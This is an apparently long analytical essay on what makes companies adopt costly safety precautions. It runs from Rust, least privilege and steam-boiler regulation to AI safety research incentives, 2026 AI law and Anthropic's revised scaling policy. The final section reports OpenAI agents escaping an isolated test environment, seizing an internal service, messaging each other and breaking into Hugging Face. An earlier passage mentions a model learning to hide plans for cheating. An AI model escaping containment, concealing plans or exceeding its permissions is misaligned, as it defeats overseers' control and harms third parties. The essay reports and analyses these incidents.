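The model predicts rapid adoption once a safer method also saves money, which is roughly what happened. But Google says it adopted Rust for security, and Vander Stoep calls the effect on speed "the biggest surprise". So the time savings cannot explain the original decision, though they probably helped Rust spread. Google also had its own reasons to want fewer vulnerabilities, since it has to repair them and its name is on the product.

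Rust improved memory safety where decades of warnings to C programmers had failed, because its designers made code safer without most of the usual loss of capability. This suggests that researchers who want companies to adopt a safety principle with large drawbacks may achieve more by reducing those drawbacks than by repeating the argument for the principle.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in 1975, and hardly any security engineer would dispute it. It has spread much less evenly than Rust did at Google because it is a daily inconvenience: someone has to work out what access each task needs and revise it when the task changes. A task with too little access fails at once and the user complains, while excess access causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. Administrators therefore get constant feedback that pushes them towards granting too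 much.

The conflict is sharper for AI agents, because people buy an agent to do things they have not planned in detail. An agent that arranges business travel, for example, needs to read some emails, check a calendar and pay for tickets. With access to the entire mailbox and a company credit card, it can rebook a cancelled flight at midnight on its own. If it can read only emails from airlines and must ask before each payment, a mistake or a malicious email can do much less damage, but the traveller may have to wake up to approve the new ticket.

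Frequent requests for approval also tire the people who answer them. After forty harmless requests in a day, many users will approve the next one without reading it, and the safeguard no longer protects them. Saltzer and Schroeder foresaw the general problem. One of their principles was that protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely.

It is also often unclear who should set the limits. The company that trains a model may sell access to other companies, which build their own products with it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that these products may lack the safeguards in the developer's own app. They found little or no published research on how widely these other companies add their own safeguards.

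The obvious remedy is software that works out the access a task needs, grants it automatically and withdraws it when the task ends. This would do for permissions what Rust did for memory, by making narrow access the quickest option. It is fairly easy for a routine job such as a nightly backup. For an open-ended request, the software has to predict what the agent will need, and a wrong prediction interrupts the work. Narrow access will therefore probably still make agents somewhat less capable, and if the model is right, companies will give them more access than Hand's test would justify.

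### What AI companies choose to research

Chatbot developers very quickly adopted one safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that they would rate highly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that researchers first developed this as a safety technique. It made chatbots less likely to insult people or give advice on committing crimes. It also made them much more useful, because a model without this training tends to continue the user's text instead of answering the question.

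A safety method can be profitable without being less safe. A chatbot's refusal to help with a crime protects potential victims equally well whether its developer was thinking of them or of customers. But commercial pressure can favour the part of a method that pleases customers. Chatbots often claim to share their users' opinions, and people may well reward this when they rate answers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on forms of human feedback that were ready to use. They expected companies to pay less attention to more speculative forms, such as having two AI systems argue so that a person can judge a question too hard to check directly.

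Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was on improving human feedback. Only three dealt with a model's tendency to seek power. Delaney and colleagues note that suppressing this tendency could make products less valuable, because the persistence involved also helps a system manage a supply chain. No papers covered the topic closest to containment, controlling untrusted AI, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is inclined to.

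The pattern fits the commercial explanation, but not perfectly. The second-largest group, with 19 papers, was about explaining what happens inside a model, although the commercial benefit of that work is indirect. Anthropic wrote most of these, perhaps because of its founders' interests. No papers covered the safety of several AI systems interacting, even though companies would profit from agents that cooperate well. The count also leaves out unpublished work and research that came too late to include, such as OpenAI's 2025 work on a model that learned to hide its plans for cheating.

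Strauss and colleagues looked at a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025, and compared five companies with six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI mentioned one of these subjects, which Strauss and colleagues blame on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with distant catastrophes. But the figure for the universities was only 6%, so incentives peculiar to companies cannot explain most of the neglect.

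The individual subjects are more revealing. Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, and universities published 28. Relative to their total output, the companies wrote about twice as much on accuracy:

$$\frac{24}{1{,}527} \approx 1.6\% \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{28}{3{,}578} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The pattern was reversed for misinformation, at 0.5% of the companies' papers and 1.5% of the universities'. Customers pay for accurate answers, but misinformation mostly harms people who did not buy the product. The counts are small and a keyword search will miss some papers, but the pattern fits the model's prediction.

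### Safety scores that rise with capability

If safety and capability overlap, a company can report progress on safety without doing extra work on it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this could happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on 12 tests of reasoning and knowledge, weighted to best separate the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety tests.

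| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
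| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5%, so the first three safety tests were at least as closely related to capability as those tests were to each other. Ren and colleagues found this kind of overlap in around half of the safety tests. A developer could raise its scores on these simply by training a larger model. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on the last two tests, so ordinary commercial development would increase the danger.

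With only 26 models, the individual figures are imprecise. A correlation of 40%, the upper limit of what Ren and colleagues call "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from nearly zero to almost 70%. The strongest results are reliable enough, but all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the same numbers may not hold for current ones.

The improvement can still be real when the correlation is high. People are better off with a chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions, even if its developer only wanted a cleverer product. Ren and colleagues mainly conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve. Readers of a company's safety report can apply the same reasoning, since good results on truthfulness are weak evidence that the company has also done safety work that brings it no commercial benefit.

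### The reward for being new

Novelty affects adoption separately from usefulness, because a new safeguard may attract customers or attention that an old one does not. The precaution described earlier costs \$4 million a year and saves the company \$1 million in expected losses. If it also brings in \$5 million in its launch year and nothing afterwards, the company gains \$2 million that year and loses \$3 million in every later one. The company therefore has a reason to build the safeguard, advertise it and let it lapse. This applies to safeguards that need regular work, such as reviewing who has access to what, but not to a steering wheel that collapses safely, which needs no further spending once it is in the car.

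Researchers have a similar incentive, because journals and conferences mostly publish new results. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was a value in 87% of the papers, and that novelty was also among the most common values, though papers rarely stated such values explicitly. Birhane argues in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) that even technical values such as accuracy are not politically neutral.

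These findings describe only the most cited papers, so without a comparison to rarely cited papers, they do not prove that novelty led to more citations. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to other computer science subfields but left the connection with citations and funding for future work.

If novelty does bring credit, that is a problem for safety, because many of the most useful principles are old. Confirming that an existing safeguard still works on this year's model is valuable but may be hard to publish. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* warns that results nobody can reproduce are a poor foundation for later work. Safeguards also need to be replicated, because an engineer who relies on one needs to know that it has worked for someone other than its inventor.

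### When the market rewards safety

A good reputation for safety is worth money. Delaney and colleagues expect it to attract customers and skilled employees, and they cite surveys in which most people were worried about AI. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its Bing chatbot threatened users. Delaney and colleagues also point out that companies can sell more reliable systems for riskier work. Competition can spread a safeguard too. GM had argued against seat belts for years, but began offering them in late 1955, soon after Ford's campaign started.

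Reputation is most effective at making companies prevent failures that customers can see. A chatbot that threatens people quickly makes the news, but customers can't tell that an agent has too much access until something goes wrong. Large corporate customers can do more than the public because they can demand inspections and write safeguards into contracts. But they also use contracts to protect their own budgets. Southwest was a highly expert customer, yet its contract penalised Boeing if Southwest's pilots needed more training.

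Companies may also fear that one firm's disaster will damage the whole industry, for example by frightening customers or provoking harsh rules. Suppose a disaster at any one of five similar companies would cost each of them \$1 billion. Each can pay \$4 million a year to lower its own chance of causing one by 0.1 percentage points. Acting alone would save a company only \$1 million in expected losses, so it declines. If all five act, each saves \$5 million, because it also benefits from the other four companies' precautions.

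All five would therefore be better off with a common rule, but each would do even better by breaking the rule while the others followed it. A company that cheats saves \$4 million a year and loses only the \$1 million benefit it got from its own care, so it comes out \$3 million ahead. A voluntary agreement will hold only if the companies can check on each other and penalize cheating by more than \$3 million a year.

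## How law, liability and insurance make costly precautions pay

Companies that would all gain from a common safety rule still need someone to check on them and punish those that break it. Steam boiler owners were in this position for most of the nineteenth century, and people tried four ways of getting them to spend money on safety. In the adoption model, each raises what a company gains from taking a precaution or what it loses by leaving it out.

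| Lever | Why the precaution starts to pay | How the lever can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An owner without the precaution may lose permission to operate | Inspectors have no proper test, have no power, or depend on the owner for their income |
| Liability | The owner pays for harm to other people | Victims can't afford to sue, or the owner can't afford to pay |
| Insurance pricing | A rare disaster becomes a yearly bill, which shrinks when the risk does | The insurer covers only a small part of the loss, can't tell good risks from bad, or refuses to cover any |
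| Technical code | Competitors have to bear the same cost | The code requires the wrong thing, or something out of date |

### Bricks on the safety valve

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to burst. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built high-pressure engines. They fitted valves to release steam when pressure rose too high and lead plugs to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing, partly because designers did not yet understand boilers. Designers had also assumed that owners and operators would behave sensibly, but an owner could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety devices. Leveson tells this story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay printed in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

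Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that people often put bricks on boiler safety valves to raise the pressure. A factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Recorded boiler explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s, with 209 deaths, to 483 in the 1860s, with 710 deaths. Better records and more boilers explain part of the rise, but deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of the country's stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869.

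### Two steamboat laws

In the United States, the most notorious explosions were on steamboats. Invention and Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 boats that blew up on western rivers over about three decades, and 45 elsewhere. In 1817 a panel advising Philadelphia's city council recommended regulations, but the state legislature did not enact them. Congress acted only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people.

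*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the resulting law as the first federal safety regulation. It required two inspections a year but did not say what inspectors should look for. Inspectors' only income was the \$5 fee that boat owners paid for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

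In 1852 Congress replaced this with much stricter rules for passenger boats. The government now paid the inspectors, who could order changes at any time, a power the NTSB still lacks. Once a year they filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so that nobody could weigh it down, and engineers and pilots needed licences. Congress also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamer until it complied, so an owner who ignored the law could not legally carry passengers.

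In a letter printed in Scientific American as *The New Steamboat Law*, a promoter of the law wrote that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in its first seven months, compared with more than 500 people killed in the same months of 1852. The 1852 figure probably includes deaths from fires and collisions, because the rates that Langlois and colleagues calculated imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in that whole year. But their rates also imply a large drop in explosion deaths, to about 10 in 1853.

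They measured safety in explosions per person-mile, which adjusts for the enormous growth in traffic. The table below shows their yearly rates averaged over eight-year periods.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838, before the weak law took effect | 19.5 | 208 |
| 1839–1846, after it | 9.7 | 74 |
| 1845–1852, before the strict law took effect | 8.7 | 96 |
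| 1853–1860, after it | 2.3 | 28 |

On these figures, the rate of explosions halved even under the weak law of 1838, but river travel had been getting safer since the 1820s. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no significant effect of the law. They do not report the size of their estimate, so a modest effect remains possible.

The law of 1852 passed the same test. In their main model, the logarithm of the explosion rate fell by 1.049 when the law took effect, after allowing for the trend, the age of the boats and crowding on board. Since

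$$e^{-1.049} \approx 0.35,$$

explosions fell to about 35% of the expected rate, a reduction of 65%. The uncertainty in their estimate allows for anything from about 34% to 81%. Their forecast of what would have happened without the law implies that it prevented about 80 explosions in eight years, during which 47 occurred.

### What else made steamboats safer

Langlois and colleagues argue that steamboat owners and engineers were already making boats steadily safer before the government stepped in. Their paper challenges the historian John Burke, who had described the unregulated industry as failing. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. Just before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump, called a "doctor", that kept working when the boat stopped. Ownership also became more concentrated,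 which gave each owner more reason to train and supervise the crew.

Research also helped make boilers safer. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with federal money, blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories about explosions. It printed only 500 copies of its report, and many boatmen went on believing the old theories. In 1849 the Patent Office printed and distributed 10,000 copies of long extracts. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the laws.

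Their own numbers do not really support that suggestion. The new pump and the 1849 report both came before the law, so an effect from either should have appeared earlier, but tests using 1848 and 1850 as the turning point found no significant drop. The evidence is still thin because it comes from a first draft with 36 yearly observations and estimated mileages. A sign error also appears to have raised one of the draft's test statistics from about 3.9 to 5.3, although the corrected figure still supports a change after 1852. The law probably caused most of the sudden improvement in the 1850s but not the long-term decline, which alone would have closed much of the gap by 1860.

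### Voluntary inspection in Britain

British engineers tried boiler inspection without a law requiring it. In January 1855 William Fairbairn, a well-known engineer, helped found an association in Manchester whose inspectors examined members' boilers for 30 shillings (£1.50) a year each. He wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association paid nothing if an inspected boiler burst, which put off some owners. In 1859 a rival company began to combine inspection with insurance. The association objected that insurance would make people careless, but by 1864 it had lost so much business that it offered a financial guarantee of its own.

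Fewer than 20,000 boilers had independent inspections in 1870, out of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000. Bartrip's figures make it possible to see why. If there were 100,000 boilers and 48 exploded each year, as in the 1860s, the yearly chance was about 0.05%. A serious explosion at Batley, which killed 16 people, did £3,000 of damage. For damage of that size, the expected yearly loss was

$$\frac{48}{100{,}000} \times 3{,}000 \approx 1.44 \text{ pounds}.$$

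Even an inspection that prevented every explosion would have saved the average owner slightly less than its fee. Most explosions probably did less damage than this estimate allows for, and owners also lost output while a boiler was shut for examination. Deaths added little to owners' losses because owners rarely paid for them. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". An injured worker usually lost in court if a fellow worker had caused the accident, and one engineer knew of no case in which a victim's family had sued a boiler owner under the Fatal Accidents Act.

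Insurance did not automatically correct this. Many owners insured their boilers for perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection. On the same figures, the insurer's expected loss on such a policy was about one shilling a year, so it had almost no financial reason to inspect, and sometimes it did not. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy. The chairman of one company knew of owners who had kept running rejected boilers, sometimes with disastrous results.

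The parliamentary committee decided against compulsory inspection in 1871. It thought preventable explosions were too rare to justify it and feared that it would make owners feel less responsible. The committee's chairman was hardly neutral, since he also sat on the Manchester association's own committee, but the calculation above gives the argument about rarity some support for the average boiler. However, an average understates the risk from the worst boilers. Witnesses said that only careful owners bought inspections, so the voluntary system missed the boilers that most needed inspecting.

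In 1882 Parliament passed a Boiler Explosions Act, which required owners to report explosions and let officials investigate them, but did not require inspections. Deaths from explosions were already falling. Bartrip finds the decline hard to explain and lists several possible causes: stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection, more careful workers, better medical care and an 1880 employers' liability law.

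The British state had not enforced any general standard for factory boilers when explosions there fell dramatically, although Leveson, in her essay, credits the fall to Britain finally enforcing high standards. By 1905 Britain had 14 deaths from boiler explosions, while the United States, with about twice as many people, had 383, a death rate roughly 14 times as high. Leveson is right that boilers became safer when people built and ran them to higher standards, but the British figures are poor evidence that the government brought this about. The American steamboat law is much better evidence of what a government can do.

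### The insurer in Hartford and the code of 1914

*Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* identifies the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, as the first American boiler insurer. Its present owner, Munich Re, says the founders saw insurance mainly as an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection would be good. A careless inspection costs an insurer money if it covers the full loss, which was not true of the steamboat inspector who was paid \$5 per inspection.

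Voluntary insurance still left many boilers unsafe. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), records 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880. No state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

On 20 March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A manager at the Hartford company said the cause was a defect "impossible to discover", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). The company sold inspections, so it had a reason to say this. But if he was right, more inspections would not have helped, and the remedy had to be a rule about how manufacturers build boilers.

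Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after ASME helped overcome manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". ASME then wrote a general code. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was a small book of 114 pages, according to ASME's account. Volunteers from manufacturers and users helped to write it, so its drafters knew what a workshop could build. If states or customers require a shared code, it also keeps careless manufacturers from undercutting careful ones, and it spares both from building a different boiler for every state.

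### Tugs without radios

A court can make a precaution pay even where no code requires it. In March 1928 the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a harbour in Delaware in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, and the second that day predicted stronger winds. The crews missed it because the only receivers aboard were the masters' private sets, which did not work.

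In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug owner liable for not supplying radios, even though only one line supplied them. Learned Hand, who wrote the reasonable-care test 15 years later, reasoned that a suitable set was cheap, fairly reliable and protected the barges against a danger the crew could learn about in no other way. He wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what is required.

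Lawyers remember the case for that principle, but the decision was narrower. Hand did not have to overrule an established custom, because some tugs had radios and others did not. The barges were also unfit for the voyage, with pumps that failed, so the tugs' owner had to pay only half the damages for the barges themselves.

The judgment came four years after the storm, when everyone knew that the barges had sunk. In the drawbridge experiment, jurors found a precaution more necessary after a flood than planners had beforehand, and hindsight probably affects judges too. But this court had unusually good evidence of how the risk had looked at the time. Four other tows had gone into the Delaware harbour that afternoon. Those of their masters who testified had received the morning forecast or something like it, and had decided to take no chances before they knew how bad the storm would be.

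The ruling gives companies a reason to watch for new safeguards instead of waiting for their competitors to adopt them. It also leaves them unsure which safeguards a court will later demand. A company may respond by buying safeguards that would look good in a trial, or by avoiding research that would document a danger.

### Old designs, established firms and paperwork

In 1869 Henry Hiller, the chief engineer of a British boiler insurer, objected that government rules would interfere with improvements in boilers. He was defending his own business, but the objection was reasonable. The American law of 1852, for example, limited steamboat boilers to 110 pounds per square inch, so an engineer who designed a stronger boiler could not use its full strength. The water-pressure test avoided this problem because a boiler of any design passed if it withstood the pressure.

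Officials can also choose the wrong device. Under the law of 1852, the Treasury Department introduced a patented safety guard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) presents the guard as a failure that set working engineers against the inspection service's experts.

Established firms may shape the rules for their own benefit. Steamboat owners supported licences for engineers, and Langlois and colleagues suggest this may have been because licensing moved some of the cost of training onto the government and the engineers. British insurers lobbied against state inspection, which would have competed with their own inspections. Rules also accumulate, and ASME's code has grown from 114 pages to 28 books. A large manufacturer can employ people to read them all, but a new one may struggle.

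These are good reasons for rules to test results rather than list approved parts, and to let inspectors accept a new design that passes. They are weaker reasons for having no rules, because British boiler owners were free to innovate for decades and many of them put bricks on their safety valves.

### AI law at the end of 2026

AI developers now face early versions of the same levers, and not all of them bind yet.

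The European Commission has the strongest powers currently in force. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, ordering changes, and fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. That could outweigh the cost of many precautions if the company expects the Commission to find the fault.

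New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The reporting requirement resembles Britain's act of 1882, which produced better information about boiler explosions but gave nobody the power to shut down an unsafe boiler. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, is closer to inspection.

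On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the non-binding White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The closest parallel is the Manchester association, whose inspectors were competent but could only advise. One of the association's purposes was to make a law unnecessary. The accord covers more of its industry, because a few companies build most of the leading models, whereas more than four fifths of British boilers went uninspected.

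Two details of the steamboat laws matter for any AI audit: who chooses and pays the auditor, and what the auditor tests. A developer that does both the choosing and the paying can take its business elsewhere if the findings are unwelcome. As for the tests, inspectors had no standard to apply under the 1838 law, but under the 1852 law they had a pump and a gauge. AI auditors have no single measurement like that for a whole model, but they can check particular safeguards, for example by trying to make an agent reach files outside its permissions. Without such tests, an audit may only confirm that the developer has the right documents, and the law would then reward developers for having them.

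### Suing and insuring AI developers

If courts follow *The T. J. Hooper*, an AI developer cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors omit the same safeguard. Once one company limits what its agents can access at a reasonable cost, the others will find it harder to justify not doing the same. A victim would still have to prove that the missing safeguard caused the harm, and courts would have to divide the blame between the developer, the company that built a product on its model, and the user.

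Liability also has a ceiling, as the steamboat owners showed. A company worth \$50 billion that causes \$1 trillion of damage can pay at most

$$\frac{50}{1{,}000} = 5\%$$

of the loss before it is bankrupt. The company in the earlier example had to bear more than 40% of the loss before its precaution paid for itself. Lawsuits can therefore make developers careful about ordinary harms, but they are a weak lever against the largest ones.

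Compulsory insurance could raise the ceiling if insurers were willing to sell enough of it, but some are moving to reduce cover. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. An exclusion may push a company to be careful, because it has to bear the loss itself. But an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect it, so it will not inspect AI systems as the Hartford company inspected boilers. Specialised cover does exist, and Munich Re has insured against underperforming AI systems since 2018.

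Insurers have a sound reason to be cautious about AI, because one flaw could cause losses for many customers at once. One boiler bursting did not make others burst, so an insurer with many customers could predict its yearly losses fairly well. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing \$1 million each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about \$10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than \$20 million. If all the firms use the same AI model and share its flaw, the insurer instead has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying \$1 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve, and it could learn very little from 20 years without a claim about whether its price was right.

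## What AI developers promised and what they built

Most AI developers made their first written safety promises before any law required them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies. The companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, to secure their models and systems, and to earn the public's trust. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

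*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) compares the companies' promises with their public record. The commitments that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could keep them without changing anything it already sold. The White House changed this wording that September, when eight more companies signed.

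At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. However, each company sets its own level and decides for itself whether a model has reached it. Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

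### What the scores measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has reviewers give AI companies letter grades like those used in American schools. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six groups. Five of the companies received these grades.

| Group (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
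|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Current harms (9) | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

The three leading companies each got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, meaning dangers that could threaten humanity. More than a quarter of the indicators are about information sharing, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more. Publishing is worth encouraging, but a document can describe a safeguard that doesn't work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

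In July 2026, for example, Anthropic received the highest grades of any company, but some of its safety tests had already been running with an internet connection they were not supposed to have. The reviewers could not have read about this fault because Anthropic had not noticed it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers products instead of companies. It documents 30 widely used AI agents under six headings, including safety, evaluation, and autonomy and control. It also notes that nobody clearly knows some basic facts, such as who is developing the most influential agents and where people are using them. Victorian engineers, by contrast, could estimate how many boilers Britain had. The index is a useful start on a census of agents, but it also depends largely on what developers disclose. Someone would have to test an agent's permissions to find out whether they limit what it can do.

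Comparing editions of an index can also show when companies retreat from promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic's decision is the easiest to examine because the company explained its reasons at length.

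### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. That implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. The pledge was close to a requirement because it specified who had to act and when, although Anthropic checked its own compliance.

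A new version without the pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected clearer evidence of when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

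Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped.

Anthropic's main argument, which it repeats in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do useful safety research. This is the problem of the five companies that would all gain from a common rule, except that here a company that acts alone may also make matters worse.

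Some invented numbers show what this argument needs. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, which makes roughly 5% in total. If one of them stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4%. Stopping does harm only if the yearly risk *r* from each of the other four then rises so far that

$$4r > 5\%, \quad\text{or}\quad r > 1.25\%.$$

One competitor's departure would have to make the other developers a quarter more dangerous. If the developer that left was unusually careful, with a risk of only 0.5%, the others' risk would have to rise by only an eighth. So the argument is strongest for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals and whose research they use. It isn't absurd, but nobody can measure these effects well, and the company estimating them earns money by continuing. Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not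 yet arisen".

Critics objected as much to how Anthropic had presented the old promise as to its removal. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

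The old policy had an escape clause, however. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, therefore doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still think that removing the pledge makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have caused a scandal. A pause would also have been a convincing signal to governments that the danger was serious.

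After some initial dismay, they came to view the change more favourably, because they thought an honest policy was better than one the company would not have followed. Anthropic changed the rule rather than keeping it on paper and not following it, which is the decoupling Meyer and Rowan would have expected. The change at least let outsiders see what Anthropic was no longer promising. The old rule had also risked discouraging candour, since admitting that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

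Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and now also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of goals that it calls public but not binding. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system that could find ways past the company's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers it rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026. Although Anthropic judges its own progress, a goal with a deadline and a repeatable comparison is a better requirement than many of the promises made in 2023.

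### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

AI companies test their models partly because they promised to. To learn what a criminal could do with a model, they often test it without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Those tests depend on containment, a principle that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accepted. Containment failed at both companies during 2026, and their safety tests endangered other people.

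In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, running them as agents in an environment it had designed to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, describes these events and the warnings that preceded them.

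| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's people knew or did |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training had reached the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team saw some of this and saw agents exchanging messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a security test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They took it offline and repaired the known weaknesses |
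| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents began to get out again by a different route |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to suspect its own agents, and it stopped the tests |

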